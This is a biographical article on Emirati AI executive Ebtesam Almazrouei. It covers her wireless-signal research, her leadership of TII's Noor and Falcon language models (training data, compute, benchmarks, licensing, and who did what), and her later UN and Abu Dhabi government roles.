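# Ebtesam Almazrouei: her career, the Falcon language models and her public roles in AI

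## Education, telecoms work and the AI unit at TII

Ebtesam Almazrouei is an Emirati engineer and AI executive best known for Falcon, a family of language models that Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) released in 2023. She ran TII's AI unit at the time and shares credit for leading the Falcon work with two colleagues. By November 2026 she held an executive post at Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance and chaired the UN-backed AI for Good Impact Initiative, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«أول إماراتية» رائدة في الذكاء الاصطناعي توجّه رسالة لبنات الوطن* (2026), an Arabic news report on a talk she gave in Dubai.

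A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. One that does this well enough can also answer questions, summarise and write. It reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and its size is the number of parameters, so a "13B" model has 13 billion. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, though the licence may limit how they use them.

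TII is a state-funded institute for applied research. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute (TII)* describes it as part of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the emirate's research body. For Hot Chips 2023, a conference on processor design, TII listed ten research centres, covering subjects including cryptography, rocket propulsion and AI.

### Degrees and the "first Emirati" claim

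According to a 2022 profile in the Dubai newspaper Khaleej Times, Almazrouei earned a BSc in communication and electrical engineering at United Arab Emirates University, then a master's degree and a PhD in electrical and computer engineering at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi. She told the paper that she had identified AI and the Internet of Things (everyday devices that exchange data over a network) as the next breakthrough technologies and decided to steer her career towards them. She said the UAE's 2017 national AI strategy confirmed her choice.

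The same profile called her the first Emirati with a doctorate in "artificial intelligence for wireless communication engineering and computer science". Later versions limit the claim to women. The World AI Cannes Festival, where she spoke in February 2024, billed her as the first Emirati woman with such a doctorate, and Emarat Al Youm also used the feminine form in 2026, adding that the degree came from Khalifa University. Nobody claims that she was the first Emirati with a doctorate in AI, and the long phrase describes a research speciality, since the degree is in electrical and computer engineering. None of the three sources cites a register of doctorates or any other evidence. The narrower wording is safer to repeat, but it also rests on profiles and press coverage.

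### Research on radio signals

Her papers from Khalifa University show what "AI for wireless communication" meant in practice. Wi-Fi and a version of the LTE phone standard can both use the 5 GHz radio band, which requires no licence. To share it without interfering with each other, devices need to know what else is transmitting, as does a regulator looking for violations. In two 2019 papers, *A Deep Learning Approach to Radio Signal Denoising* and *Using AutoEncoders for Radio Signal Denoising*, Almazrouei, Gianini and colleagues trained neural networks to remove noise from radio signals. They suggested that a second network could then identify the cleaned signal. In *Robust Computationally-Efficient Wireless Emitter Classification Using Autoencoders and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Almazrouei, Gianini and colleagues built a system that did both.

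They started from a simple description of what a receiver picks up:

r = H(s) + G(s)

Here s is the signal the device sent, H is everything that changes it on the way (echoes off walls, obstacles and the frequency shift caused by movement), and G is random noise. The method turns r into a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other, by using a short-time Fourier transform to cut the signal into brief slices and measure the strength of each frequency in each slice. Each standard produces its own visual pattern, which is clearest in the preamble that opens a Wi-Fi packet. The team reduced every image to black and white by comparing each pixel with the average, and resized it to 128 by 128 pixels.

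The next stage is a denoising autoencoder, a network in two halves. The first half compresses the noisy image from 16,384 pixels into a code of 512 values, and the second half rebuilds an image from that code. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the rebuilt image and the spectrogram of the signal as originally sent, which requires keeping the pattern in the code and discarding the noise. A second network, a convolutional one (a type that slides small filters across an image to find features), then classifies the code as LTE or one of four generations of Wi-Fi.

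No suitable collection of recordings existed, so the team simulated one in MATLAB, an engineering program. The simulated data covered five kinds of signal path at five noise levels, with 10,000 pairs of clean and corrupted spectrograms for each of the 25 combinations. Across all of them, the system identified the right standard 91% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy averaged 95.44% in light to moderate noise and 82.55% in the two noisiest settings. The worst single result was 55%, where noise was as strong as the signal.

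The comparison with other methods is less convincing than those figures. Most of the standard image networks the team tested scored 20% even on the cleanest data, with a precision of 4% and a recall of 20%. A network that gives the same answer to every input would get exactly these scores, so these networks had probably failed to train at all, and their scores are little guide to how a well-tuned network would do. The reduction in computation is easier to believe. Almazrouei and colleagues counted 68.4 million arithmetic operations for their classifier and 11.4 billion for Inception-V3, the only large network that scored noticeably above chance, at 59.8%. That reduction matters for a cheap, low-power receiver, though the paper contains no test on real radio traffic.

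### Work with BT, Etisalat and Khalifa University

Her career before TII is the least documented part of the record. According to a 2023 Women in Tech speaker profile and a later one from the Dubai International Project Management Forum, she worked in the telecommunications industry, delivering "business solutions" for BT, the UAE operator Etisalat and Khalifa University. The subjects included connected devices, autonomous vehicles, 5G and wireless localisation (finding a device's position from its radio signal). Khaleej Times wrote that she had "led multiple projects in partnership with" the same three organisations and taught courses on AI and big data for organisations across the UAE. None of these profiles names a project, a product or a date.

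Her papers from 2019 and 2021 list her address as the Emirates ICT Innovation Center (EBTIC) at Khalifa University, which fits partnership projects run from a university centre better than a staff job at either telecoms company. Such projects would also explain why a university appears in a list of industry clients. She stayed involved in telecoms afterwards, and by 2022 she sat on the steering board of the Wireless World Research Forum, an international body for research on mobile communications.

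### The AI Cross-Center Unit

She probably moved to TII in 2021 or very early in 2022. The radio paper of April 2021 gives only her Khalifa University address, but the Technology Innovation Institute (2022) quoted her as director of its AI Cross-Center Unit (AICCU) when it announced the Arabic model Noor on 13 April 2022.

TII was hiring quickly at that point. In October 2021 The National's *Abu Dhabi to open AI research centre to drive high tech innovation* (2021) described plans for an AI centre on the institute's Masdar City campus, which would have 50 staff in 2022 and would gather data and develop algorithms for TII's commercial projects. Technology Innovation Institute's *Advanced Technology Research Council announces new commercialization arm* reports 65 partnership agreements in twelve months and 101 Emiratis hired as associate researchers and scientists. The new centre and the AICCU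 appear to be the same unit, or nearly so, because TII's slides from 2022 carry both names.

The AICCU's brief, according to Khaleej Times, was to design AI methods and systems for problems in several sectors of the economy. The biography of Almazrouei published by the World AI Cannes Festival has the fullest list of the unit's teams. It credits her with setting up groups for AI theory and algorithms; computer vision and "humanized machines"; very large AI platforms; generative AI applications; and data analytics and connected systems. It also credits her with building a supercomputer for training models. The unit also had prominent outside advisers. According to Mid-East.Info's *Technology Innovation Institute Names Two Eminent Scientists to the Board of Advisors*, TII appointed two mathematicians to its advisory board, including Alessio Figalli, who won the Fields Medal in 2018.

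Her own titles vary with the source and, more tellingly, with the year.

| Date | Source | Her role at TII |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Technology Innovation Institute | Director of the AICCU |
| 2022 | Khaleej Times | Director of the AICCU |
| 2023 | Women in Tech | Executive Director, Acting Chief AI Researcher and Co-Founder |
| February 2024 | World AI Cannes Festival | Formerly Executive Director, Acting Chief AI Researcher and Founder |
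| 2025 or later | Dubai International Project Management Forum | Formerly Executive Director and Chief AI Researcher; "founded" the AICCU |

Later descriptions of Almazrouei's role changed "co-founder" to "founder" and dropped "acting" from "acting chief researcher". Some independent evidence supports "acting". In April 2022 the unit's chief researcher was Mérouane Debbah, according to TII. When the Technology Innovation Institute (2024) made Hakim Hacid chief researcher of its AI centre, it noted that he had previously been executive director and acting chief researcher, the titles Almazrouei had held in 2023. So the institute treated the full title as a separate appointment. Whether she founded the unit alone is harder to settle. She was directing it within months of the first reports of an AI centre, which makes a founding role plausible, but the word "founder" appears only in speaker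 biographies, one of which has "co-founder".

### Noor

The unit's first well-known product was Noor (Arabic for "light"), an Arabic language model. TII built it with LightOn, which MultiLingual's *NOOR, the new largest NLP model for the Arabic language* describes as a Paris company that specialises in very large models. Khaleej Times credited Almazrouei with leading the team. She is also the second of five authors on the project's main paper, *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the partners built the model and how much energy it used. Six scientists worked on Noor full time for six months, three in France and three in the UAE.

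Sources differ on Noor's size. TII announced a model of 10 billion parameters, running on 128 A100s, the Nvidia chips then standard for AI training. Lakim and colleagues described four models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. *Energy Bill of Extreme-scale language models* (Debbah, Lakim and colleagues, 2022), a slide presentation from the same spring, also gives 13 billion, with 160 chips. The announcement probably covered a version that was ready in April, while a bigger one was still unfinished. The late-May paper by Lakim and colleagues calls Noor an ongoing project whose models nobody had yet deployed.

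Most of the work went into preparing the text. The team wanted 150 billion tokens of Arabic and took them from news, books, poetry, government and technical writing, and above all from 21 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software removed duplicates, identified each document's language, and scored its quality with a small language model trained on Wikipedia. Text that this model predicted very poorly was probably junk. According to the slides by Debbah and colleagues, the team deleted the marks for short vowels and merged several written forms of the letter alef, so that one word would not appear under many spellings. They also tried a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) based on Arabic word structure, but dropped it because it was too slow for production.

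Training a language model takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For 13 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens, C is about 1.2 × 10²². At the speed the team measured, a single A100 would take 33,000 hours to do this, and 160 of them would take roughly nine days.

Lakim and colleagues estimated that the whole project emitted 36.5 tonnes of CO2, a little under two years of an average American's emissions. Training accounted for 65% and flights between Paris and Abu Dhabi for 18%. The UAE's electricity was the main reason for the total, which would have been 14.9 tonnes if the same computing had been done in France. These figures exclude use of the finished model, and the researchers calculated that generating about 3 billion tokens would consume as much energy as training had. Almazrouei explained the study to the ITU,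 the UN agency for digital technology, whose article also stressed this energy use.

TII called Noor the world's largest Arabic language model, which was a fair description in April 2022, though the field was small. Noor was some seven to nine times bigger than the best earlier model that generated Arabic text, AraGPT-2, which had about 1.5 billion parameters. It was still modest by the standards of English, where GPT-3 had reached 175 billion two years before. *AraMUS* (Alghamdi, Duan and colleagues, 2023) then presented an 11-billion-parameter model as the largest for Arabic. That model was larger than Noor's announced size but smaller than the 13 billion parameters given in Noor's own paper. Later biographies of Almazrouei call Noor the "first and largest" Arabic large language model, but it was the first only if AraGPT-2 was too small to count as large.

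## The Falcon models and her part in them

TII started on Falcon within months of announcing Noor. According to Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, work on its software began in August 2022, training began that December, and all training finished in the first half of 2023. Falcon came in sizes of 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. TII released the two smaller models in May 2023 and the largest in September.

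Falcon's training text was mostly English, with some computer code and some text in other European languages. Unlike Noor's, it had no Arabic component. The team warned that the models were unlikely to work well outside English and European languages written in the Latin alphabet.

### Training on web text

In 2022 most developers trained language models on a blend of web pages and curated text, which was selected for quality from sources such as books, scientific papers and forum discussions. They generally believed that web pages alone would produce a weak model. But curated text is scarce, and larger models need more training text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) used a rule from earlier research to estimate that a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, should be trained on at least 3,500 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter.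 This was ten times what the largest public English collections held.

The team responded by building RefinedWeb, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl, the web archive also used for Noor. Software first discarded pages from a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, aimed mainly at fraud and adult content. It then extracted the main text of each remaining page and dropped whatever was not English, which left about 48% of the documents. To filter out spam, it removed pages with an abnormal length, too many symbols or heavy repetition, and cut stray lines such as navigation buttons and "like" counters, which left 23%. The last stage removed duplicates in two passes. The first used a technique called MinHash to find near-identical documents by comparing short numerical summaries of them, and the second found passages that appeared word for word elsewhere. About 12% of the archive remained, or about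 5 trillion tokens.

The Falcon team used fixed rules for all its filtering except identifying a page's language. Unlike Noor's team, it did not use a language model to filter pages for quality, because such filters can introduce biases.

To find out whether the cleaned text was good enough, the team trained small models of two sizes, varying only the training data within each size. Models with 1 billion parameters trained on 27 billion tokens, and models with 3 billion trained on 60 billion. The team tested them all on the same English questions about common sense and science, without worked examples.

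| Training text | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Web text before quality filtering | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| Web text after filtering, duplicates still in | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb (filtered, duplicates removed) | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| C4, an older web collection | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| The Pile, a curated collection | 53.4% | 57.9% |

Almazrouei and colleagues put the random variation in these scores at 0.69 points (one standard deviation). RefinedWeb's lead over The Pile, 2.8 points at the smaller size and 1.9 at the larger, is therefore probably real. Its lead over C4 is too small to rule out chance, but C4 is also web text, so the near-tie does not weaken the argument. The team did not use C4 because it was far too small for the models they planned. Removing duplicates helped more than filtering did at both sizes.

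A second experiment replaced between 1% and 100% of the RefinedWeb text with books, conversations or technical writing. None of them clearly improved the scores at any share. Once books or technical writing made up more than half of the text, the scores fell. Conversations did the least damage, perhaps because they contain questions and instructions, as the tests do.

This is good evidence for a limited claim, since the small models had at most 3 billion parameters and the tests covered only ordinary English, not programming or specialist knowledge. A larger comparison gave a similar result. A 7B model trained on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb averaged 55.3% on a set of standard tests, against 53.5% for GPT-J, a slightly smaller model trained on The Pile. Penedo and colleagues also published the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

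The team trained the main models on a mix of web text and curated sources. The final mixture was 76% English web pages, 8% web pages in other European languages, 6% books, 5% online conversations, 3% code and 2% technical writing. The team included the curated text to make the models more versatile, in ways that the tests might not measure.

### Compute and hardware

| | Falcon-7B | Falcon-40B | Falcon-180B |
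|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1,500 billion | 1,000 billion | 3,500 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 214 | 25 | 19 |
| Compute (petaflop-days) | 730 | 2,800 | 43,500 |
| A100 chips | 384 | 384 | up to 4,096 |

A petaflop-day is the work a machine does in one day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The figure for the largest model therefore comes to 43,500 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The 6ND rule used above for Noor gives the same answer:

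6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴

The rule also reproduces the figures for the two smaller models almost exactly. The Falcon team probably used it to calculate all three, so the match shows only that the paper's numbers are internally consistent. Falcon-180B took more than 300 times as much computing as the 13B version of Noor. 4,096 A100s, each running at the speed Noor's team had measured for one, would need about 108 days to train Falcon-180B, which fits the dates the Falcon team gives.

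The chips were the cheaper version of the A100, with 40 gigabytes of memory each, rented from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Links between them ran at 50 gigabits per second, a quarter of the speed in the best clusters. The small memory and slow links made the engineering harder. Training needs about 20 bytes of memory per parameter, so one copy of Falcon-180B with its working data fills 3,600 gigabytes, or 90 chips. The team wrote its own training software, Gigatron, which split each layer of the network across 8 chips, spread the layers over 8 successive stages, and ran 64 copies of this arrangement on different text. The total was 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 chips. Gigatron also divided most of the working data among the 64 copies instead of repeating it in each, which cut the memory for each copy to 765 gigabytes.

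One day of training on 4,096 chips equals more than 11 years of use for a single chip, so hardware failures were routine. Most came from corrupted memory. The model's error also jumped suddenly nine times during the training of the 40B and 180B models. When this happened, the team went back to the last good saved version and skipped the next billion tokens.

Most of the network's design came from Google's PaLM model. The main change reduced the memory needed to run Falcon. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results ("keys" and "values") for every earlier token so it doesn't have to compute them again. Falcon-180B has 232 units that use these results. In a standard design each unit would have its own store, but in Falcon they share 8. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the longest the models handled in training, this reduces the total storage from 10 gigabytes to 335 megabytes. The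 gains in test scores came from the data. None of the design changes raised scores, and in small trials the Falcon design did slightly worse than the team's baseline.

### How strong Falcon was in 2023

Falcon's reputation began with the 40B model. *Falcon Ascends*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, says it narrowly beat Meta's LLaMA to first place on a leaderboard of open models run by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. AWS quoted Almazrouei calling it "the world's top-ranking open-source language model", which was accurate for that leaderboard. The lead was brief, and by November the team's own results put Falcon-40B slightly behind the 34B version of Meta's newer LLaMA-2, which had been trained with nearly 70% more computing.

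In the November paper, the team called Falcon-180B the most powerful open model at its release. One way to test this claim is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects.

| Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | 86.5 |
| Falcon-180B | 70.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (closed) | 70.0 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 68.9 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 45.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 28.0 |

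Falcon-180B beat its main open rival by only 1.7 points, though it had about two and a half times the parameters and, by the 6ND rule, used four and a half times the computing. The smallest model scored barely above the 25 expected from guessing. The team thought the heavy use of web text might explain Falcon's relative weakness on MMLU, since technical sources are closer to the exam's content. If so, the web-first approach had a drawback that the small experiments could not have revealed.

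Falcon-180B compared better with LLaMA-2 70B on other tests. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the sensible ending to a short description, it scored 89.0 to LLaMA-2's 87.3. On a set of Python programming tasks it scored 35.4 to LLaMA-2's 30.5, though Code LLaMA, a smaller open model specialised for programming, reached 48.8. So the claim holds by a modest margin for general-purpose models with downloadable weights. The paper's bolder claim, that Falcon-180B was one of the three best language models in the world, has less support, because GPT-3.5 scored almost the same on MMLU and much higher on the programming tasks, at 48.1.

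Small differences in score also depend on how the tester asks the question. When the team listed the possible answers in the prompt, Falcon-180B's score on one set of hard science questions rose from 63.7 to 83.5. Test scores are also a poor guide to what users like. The team adapted Falcon-40B in several ways and had 15 people rate the answers to 250 prompts without knowing which version produced them. Their least favorite was the version that scored highest on a standard language test.

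Newer models have long since overtaken Falcon-180B, and TII has continued the Falcon family without Almazrouei. Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* describes Falcon-H1 Arabic, a 7B reasoning model called Falcon H1R, and designs that combine the usual kind of network with a newer type, the state-space model.

### Who did what

Almazrouei's name comes first on the Falcon paper only because the 14 names are in alphabetical order. An appendix on contributions is much more informative about who did what.

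| Work | People credited |
|---|---|
| Training software | Pannier, Hesslow |
| Web data | Penedo, Cojocaru, Malartic, Cappelli, Alobeidli |
| Running the main training | Pannier, Launay, Hesslow |
| Experiments on data | Launay, Cojocaru, Cappelli, Malartic, Hesslow |
| Evaluation | Launay, Hesslow, Malartic |
| Writing the paper | Launay, Hesslow, Cappelli, Pannier, Almazrouei |
| Leadership | Launay, Almazrouei, Debbah |

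Almazrouei appears only under leadership and writing, even counting the headings left out of this table. Mérouane Debbah appears only under leadership. Julien Launay appears under eight headings, from hardware checks to leadership. He is the only one of the three leaders with a documented part in the technical work.

Launay came to Falcon from LightOn, TII's French partner on Noor. In the June 2023 version of the RefinedWeb paper, Penedo and colleagues listed five of the nine authors, including Launay, under LightOn and the other four, including Almazrouei, under TII. The November paper lists only TII as an affiliation, so it does not show how much of the team had come through a French contractor or partner. Cryptologic Foundation's *Julien Launay*, a speaker biography, credits him with "leading the development of Falcon-180B" at TII and also places him at LightOn until 2023.

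Part of this group had left by the time TII released the 180B model. French Tech Journal's *Seed Of The Week* reports that several of them joined Hugging Face in the summer of 2023 and left that autumn to start a company, Adaptive ML. In *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup with $20 million*, published when the company announced its funding, Kahn (2024) described its founders as "the team that built" Falcon. That description is fair for the training software and the main training runs, but it leaves out the TII staff who worked on the data, as well as Almazrouei and Debbah.

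Debbah's claim to leadership is also supported outside the paper, though by his present employer, Khalifa University. Its *Professor Mérouane Debbah Named among 2026 Business Today Middle East AI 50* (2026) credits him with leading the development of Noor and "driving the creation" of Falcon. The university's staff profile lists him as TII's chief researcher from 2021 to 2023, in charge of its AI and digital science centres. His claim overlaps with Almazrouei's, since Khaleej Times had named her as the leader of the Noor team.

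Both accounts can be true, since Debbah was the senior scientist and Almazrouei directed the unit that did the work. *Technology Innovation Institute trains the state-of-the-art Falcon LLM 40B foundation model*, a 2023 AWS blog post Almazrouei co-wrote, lists her as "Project Lead for LLM Projects" as well as executive director and acting chief AI researcher. She had probably taken over the chief researcher's duties as Debbah moved to the university.

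Launay most likely led the technical work, while Almazrouei and Debbah led the project within TII. This is an inference from job titles and from the headings where each name is missing, because nobody on the team has published a definition of "leadership". It supports calling Almazrouei one of Falcon's three leaders, but not its inventor or sole creator. There is no evidence that she designed the data pipeline or ran the training.

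### From royalties to Apache 2.0

TII first released Falcon-40B under a licence that required royalties on some commercial use, although the model is usually remembered as free. The terms, which TII (2023) published in May and which also covered the 7B model, let anyone use Falcon without charge for research or other purposes that earned no revenue. A company that expected revenue had to apply to TII for permission. The standard royalty was 10% of yearly revenue attributable to the model above $1 million, so a firm that earned $3 million from a Falcon product in a year would owe $200,000. The terms also counted any other model trained on Falcon's output as a derivative work.

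These terms lasted less than a month. On 31 May TII moved Falcon-40B to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use without royalties. The 7B model has the same licence. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) attributed the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". Almazrouei, the only official quoted, said, "Waiving Falcon 40B royalties promotes inclusive tech advancements for a cohesive society." Neither statement explains why TII had wanted royalties a few weeks before. TII has not said so, but a likely reason for dropping them is that developers had little reason to build on a model with a 10% charge when they could choose others without one.

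Later accounts mostly omit the episode. TII's *Falcon 40B* presents the institute as the first in the world to open-source its model for research and commercial purposes. That is wrong even by the Falcon team's own account, since Almazrouei and colleagues name GPT-Neo, from 2021, as the first open-source large language model.

For the 180B model, TII went back to a licence of its own. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), an analysis by a European digital policy group, describes it as Apache 2.0 with two kinds of restriction added. One bans certain harmful uses. The other limits hosting. A company may build Falcon-180B into its own product, but needs separate permission from TII to sell other businesses direct access to the model or a service for adapting it. Either restriction alone puts the licence outside the accepted definition of open source.

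Open Future saw the limits on harmful use as a reasonable attempt to balance sharing with risk, though some open-source advocates reject such limits. It considered the hosting clause more troubling, because most organisations cannot run a model of this size themselves and depend on cloud companies to do it. AWS, where TII had trained the model, was already offering it to customers, and Open Future argued that the clause protected Amazon's position. That effect is plausible, but the terms between TII and Amazon are not public, so any claim that it was intended is a guess.

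The Falcon team blurred the difference in the paper's conclusion by grouping all three models under "permissive open-source licenses". Their summary of the 180B terms mentions only restrictions "related to responsible use" and omits hosting. "Open-weight" is the accurate term for Falcon-180B. The rest of the project was only partly open. The team published 600 billion of RefinedWeb's 5,000 billion tokens, and described its Gigatron software in detail but called it proprietary. TII has since continued to use its own licences. OSAI Index's *Falcon*, an entry in a database that rates how open AI models are, lists the May 2025 model Falcon-H1 under a "Falcon LLM License".

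## After TII: AIE3, the United Nations initiative, government work and honours

Almazrouei had left TII by mid-February 2024. On 13 February she spoke about AI in government at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, and the summit's programme lists her as the founder of the company AIE3. The World AI Cannes Festival, held the same month, described her TII posts as former.

The earliest date she could have left TII is less certain. The Falcon paper of late November 2023 lists her affiliation as TII, but it does the same for engineers who had moved to Hugging Face that summer. Papers often list the affiliation authors had when they did the work, even if they have since moved. She most likely left between late November and early February, though she may have left earlier in the autumn.

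None of her later biographies gives a reason for her leaving TII. Debbah and several of the Falcon engineers also left during 2023.

### AIE3 and AI71

Little is public about AIE3. In mid-2024, Gulf Today's *Emirati woman spearheads building global Artificial Intelligence ecosystems* and a press release on Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, both called it a "cutting-edge company" that provides AI to businesses and consumers. Their sentences about it are identical, which suggests they came from a single press biography. An undated profile from Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, adds only that Almazrouei develops "scalable AI solutions" and builds capacity there. None of the three names a product, a client, an investor or any staff besides her.

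It is also unclear whether the company is still active. In July 2025 she spoke at a session on AI in telecoms in Geneva, and ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* lists her among the speakers as "CEO and Founder of AIE3", alongside a government post in Abu Dhabi. The Dubai International Project Management Forum headed its profile of her with the same company title. The profile probably dates from October 2025 or later because it mentions an appointment announced that month. Emarat Al Youm's introduction to her talk in November 2026 lists her main roles without AIE3. She may have wound the company down, or the newspaper may have chosen to list only her public posts.

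AIE3 is easy to confuse with AI71, a state-backed company. The Advanced Technology Research Council, TII's parent body, launched AI71 in November 2023 to sell products built on Falcon. Cabral reports in *Abu Dhabi launches new AI company* that VentureOne, the council's commercial arm, would bring AI71 to market, starting with models for medicine, law, education and government. AI71's first partners included Amazon Web Services and the consultancy PwC, and it promised clients control over their own data. Cabral's report does not mention Almazrouei, and the only link between AIE3 and AI71 is her earlier work on Falcon.

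The launch suggests another possible motive for the hosting clause in Falcon-180B's licence. Open Future had argued that the clause protected Amazon. Less than three months after the model's release, TII's parent had its own company selling Falcon services, and the clause limited competition with that company too.

### The AI for Good Impact Initiative

AI for Good is a programme of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to find uses of AI that help with problems such as poverty, disease and climate change. It began in 2017 as an annual summit in Geneva. By May 2025 it also held more than 150 online events a year, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025). AI for Good's Impact Initiative is supposed to expand promising projects, train people and raise money, with an emphasis on developing countries.

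ITU announced Almazrouei as the initiative's chair at the Geneva summit in May 2024. She already worked with the agency as a senior AI consultant. Gulf Today reported that she chairs the Executive Impact Circle, a board that brings together senior people from governments, non-governmental organisations, industry and universities. The board sets the initiative's vision and strategy. The initiative had a financial target of 20 million Swiss francs a year.

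She chairs the board of one initiative within one UN agency. H2O.ai's award page overstates this by giving her title as "Chairperson of United Nations", a post that does not exist. Her role is also separate from the AI for Good Global Commission, which ITU set up in 2026. The commission has 40 founding members, including heads of state, company chiefs such as Amazon's Andy Jassy, and heads of UN agencies, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sunil Mittal, Mukesh Ambani Among 40 Founding Members* (2026).

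#### What the initiative has delivered

The initiative's main training project is the AI Skills Coalition, a group of partners that offers courses to officials, workers and young people. ITU (2025) announced in July that the coalition aimed to train 10,000 people that year, and that the musician will.i.am had become its goodwill ambassador. ITU's December 2025 report on its AI work restates the coalition's aims but doesn't give the number of people trained, so it is unclear whether the coalition met its target. The coalition announced three new partners at the 2026 summit, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity*.

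In 2025, ITU started the Young AI Leaders Community, a network for people aged 18 to 30, who can join a local hub or set one up. In May the plan was for six regional hubs. By December, ITU counted over 100 hubs in 50 countries and more than 650 members. The network grew fast, but it averaged only six or seven members per hub, and the count does not show how many hubs had produced a working project.

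The initiative has also organised regional events. The first, in New Delhi in 2024, took place at the Indian government's request alongside an ITU standards conference. ITU scheduled another for Johannesburg in October 2025, in partnership with the trade show AI Expo Africa. The initiative also includes several competitions, among them a robotics contest for young people and the Innovation Factory, a programme for start-ups.

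These are mostly courses, networks, contests and conferences. They fit the aim of building skills, but ITU's two reports contain much less evidence for the other aim, spreading working AI systems widely. The reports count members, hubs and events but don't measure the initiative's effect on health, schooling or incomes. ITU also wrote both reports about its own work, for its member states, while it was asking for more money for AI.

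The reports also do not mention Almazrouei or any decision by her board. ITU staff presumably run the programmes from day to day. As chair, she can fairly claim to have helped set their direction, but no public evidence supports crediting her with a particular result.

#### The fundraising target

ITU has not published a separate total for the initiative, but its donation accounts show that the target was very ambitious. ITU's *Report on Voluntary Contributions and Sponsorships Received in 2025* (2026) lists CHF 24.5 million in voluntary cash for the whole agency in 2025, and the initiative's target equals 82% of that sum.

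According to the list of donors, UNICEF gave CHF 5.7 million for centres run by Giga, a joint project to connect schools to the internet. That left CHF 18.8 million for all of ITU's other voluntarily funded work, from cybersecurity training to e-waste rules. The initiative therefore cannot have raised CHF 20 million in cash through ITU in 2025.

The real figure was probably far lower. Contributions labelled for AI for Good or the AI Skills Coalition total about CHF 3.8 million, roughly three-quarters of it sponsorship connected with the annual summit. TII, her former employer, was one of the larger sponsors, at CHF 187,500. Google gave the Skills Coalition CHF 786,136, under a heading shared with Giga, and South Korea gave it CHF 100,000. Some gifts with other labels may also have helped the initiative, and the list covers only cash, so it omits donated services and money that went directly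 to partners, but the gap remains large even with generous allowances for these.

The previous year is harder to judge. ITU's *Report on Voluntary Contributions and Sponsorships Received in 2024* (2025) gives a higher total of CHF 33.8 million but lists donors without the purpose of each gift. Almazrouei also became chair only in May 2024.

### Government and advisory posts

Almazrouei returned to government work in Abu Dhabi after about a year away, possibly less. Her August 2024 biography mentions no government job. By July 2025 she was executive director of the Office of AI and Advanced Technology at the Department of Finance, which manages the emirate's public money. She still had that title in October 2025, according to *Kazakhstan Appoints Emirati AI Expert to Presidential Council* (2025), a report from the state news agency WAM published by Emirates 24/7.

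On 18 November 2026, Emarat Al Youm called her executive director for technology advisory, a different title at the same rank and in the same department. The wording differs too much from her old title to be just a loose translation, so most likely her title had changed or her office had been reorganised. But the department does not appear to have announced a change, and the newspaper may have been describing her duties in its own words. It is not known whether she moved to a different job. There is no public account of what the AI office did under her, such as which systems it introduced or how large its budget was.

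In October 2025 Kazakhstan chose her for its 16-member Artificial Intelligence Council, which the country's president chairs. Emirates 24/7 named several of the other members, including John Hopcroft, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google; and the investor Kai-Fu Lee. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, is also a member.

She serves alongside well-known people, but the announcement of her membership is weak evidence of influence. It predicted a "pivotal role" for her in shaping policy without describing the council's powers, how often it would meet or what she would work on. She was still a member in November 2026.

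She also sits on the board of trustees of the American University of Sharjah. She had joined by October 2025 and was still on the board a year later.

### Honours

Her biographies mention six awards or lists. Most give little information about who made the choice.

| Honour | Year | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Global Leadership, Women in Tech MENA Awards | 2023 | Women in Tech |
| Leading AI Women in the World | 2023 | Not named |
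| AI 100 | 2024 | H2O.ai |
| UAE Women Pioneers | 2025 | Not named |
| Top 30 Women in Tech | Not given | Economy Middle East |
| Top 100 Global Tech Speakers | Not given | Not named |

The best documented of her honours is her place on the AI 100, a list first published in August 2024 by H2O.ai, a business AI software company. According to an account carried by Zawya, members of the public nominated candidates, language models analysed them, and experts assessed them. Those involved included H2O.ai's vice-president of data science and Evident AI, a research firm. Almazrouei appeared in a category for "AI for Good" and research scientists. Others on the list included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor; and Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase.

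The account does not give the weight of each stage or the criteria used by the language models. Such a list is also good publicity for a software company, since it honours leaders of the kind of large organisation that buys its products. H2O.ai's entry for Almazrouei closely follows her press biography, including its description of Falcon-180B as the world's most powerful open AI model. This and the wrong UN title suggest that nobody checked the entry very carefully. Emirates 24/7 later altered the list's name slightly, to "Top 100 Global AI Leaders", and dated it to 2025, a year too late.

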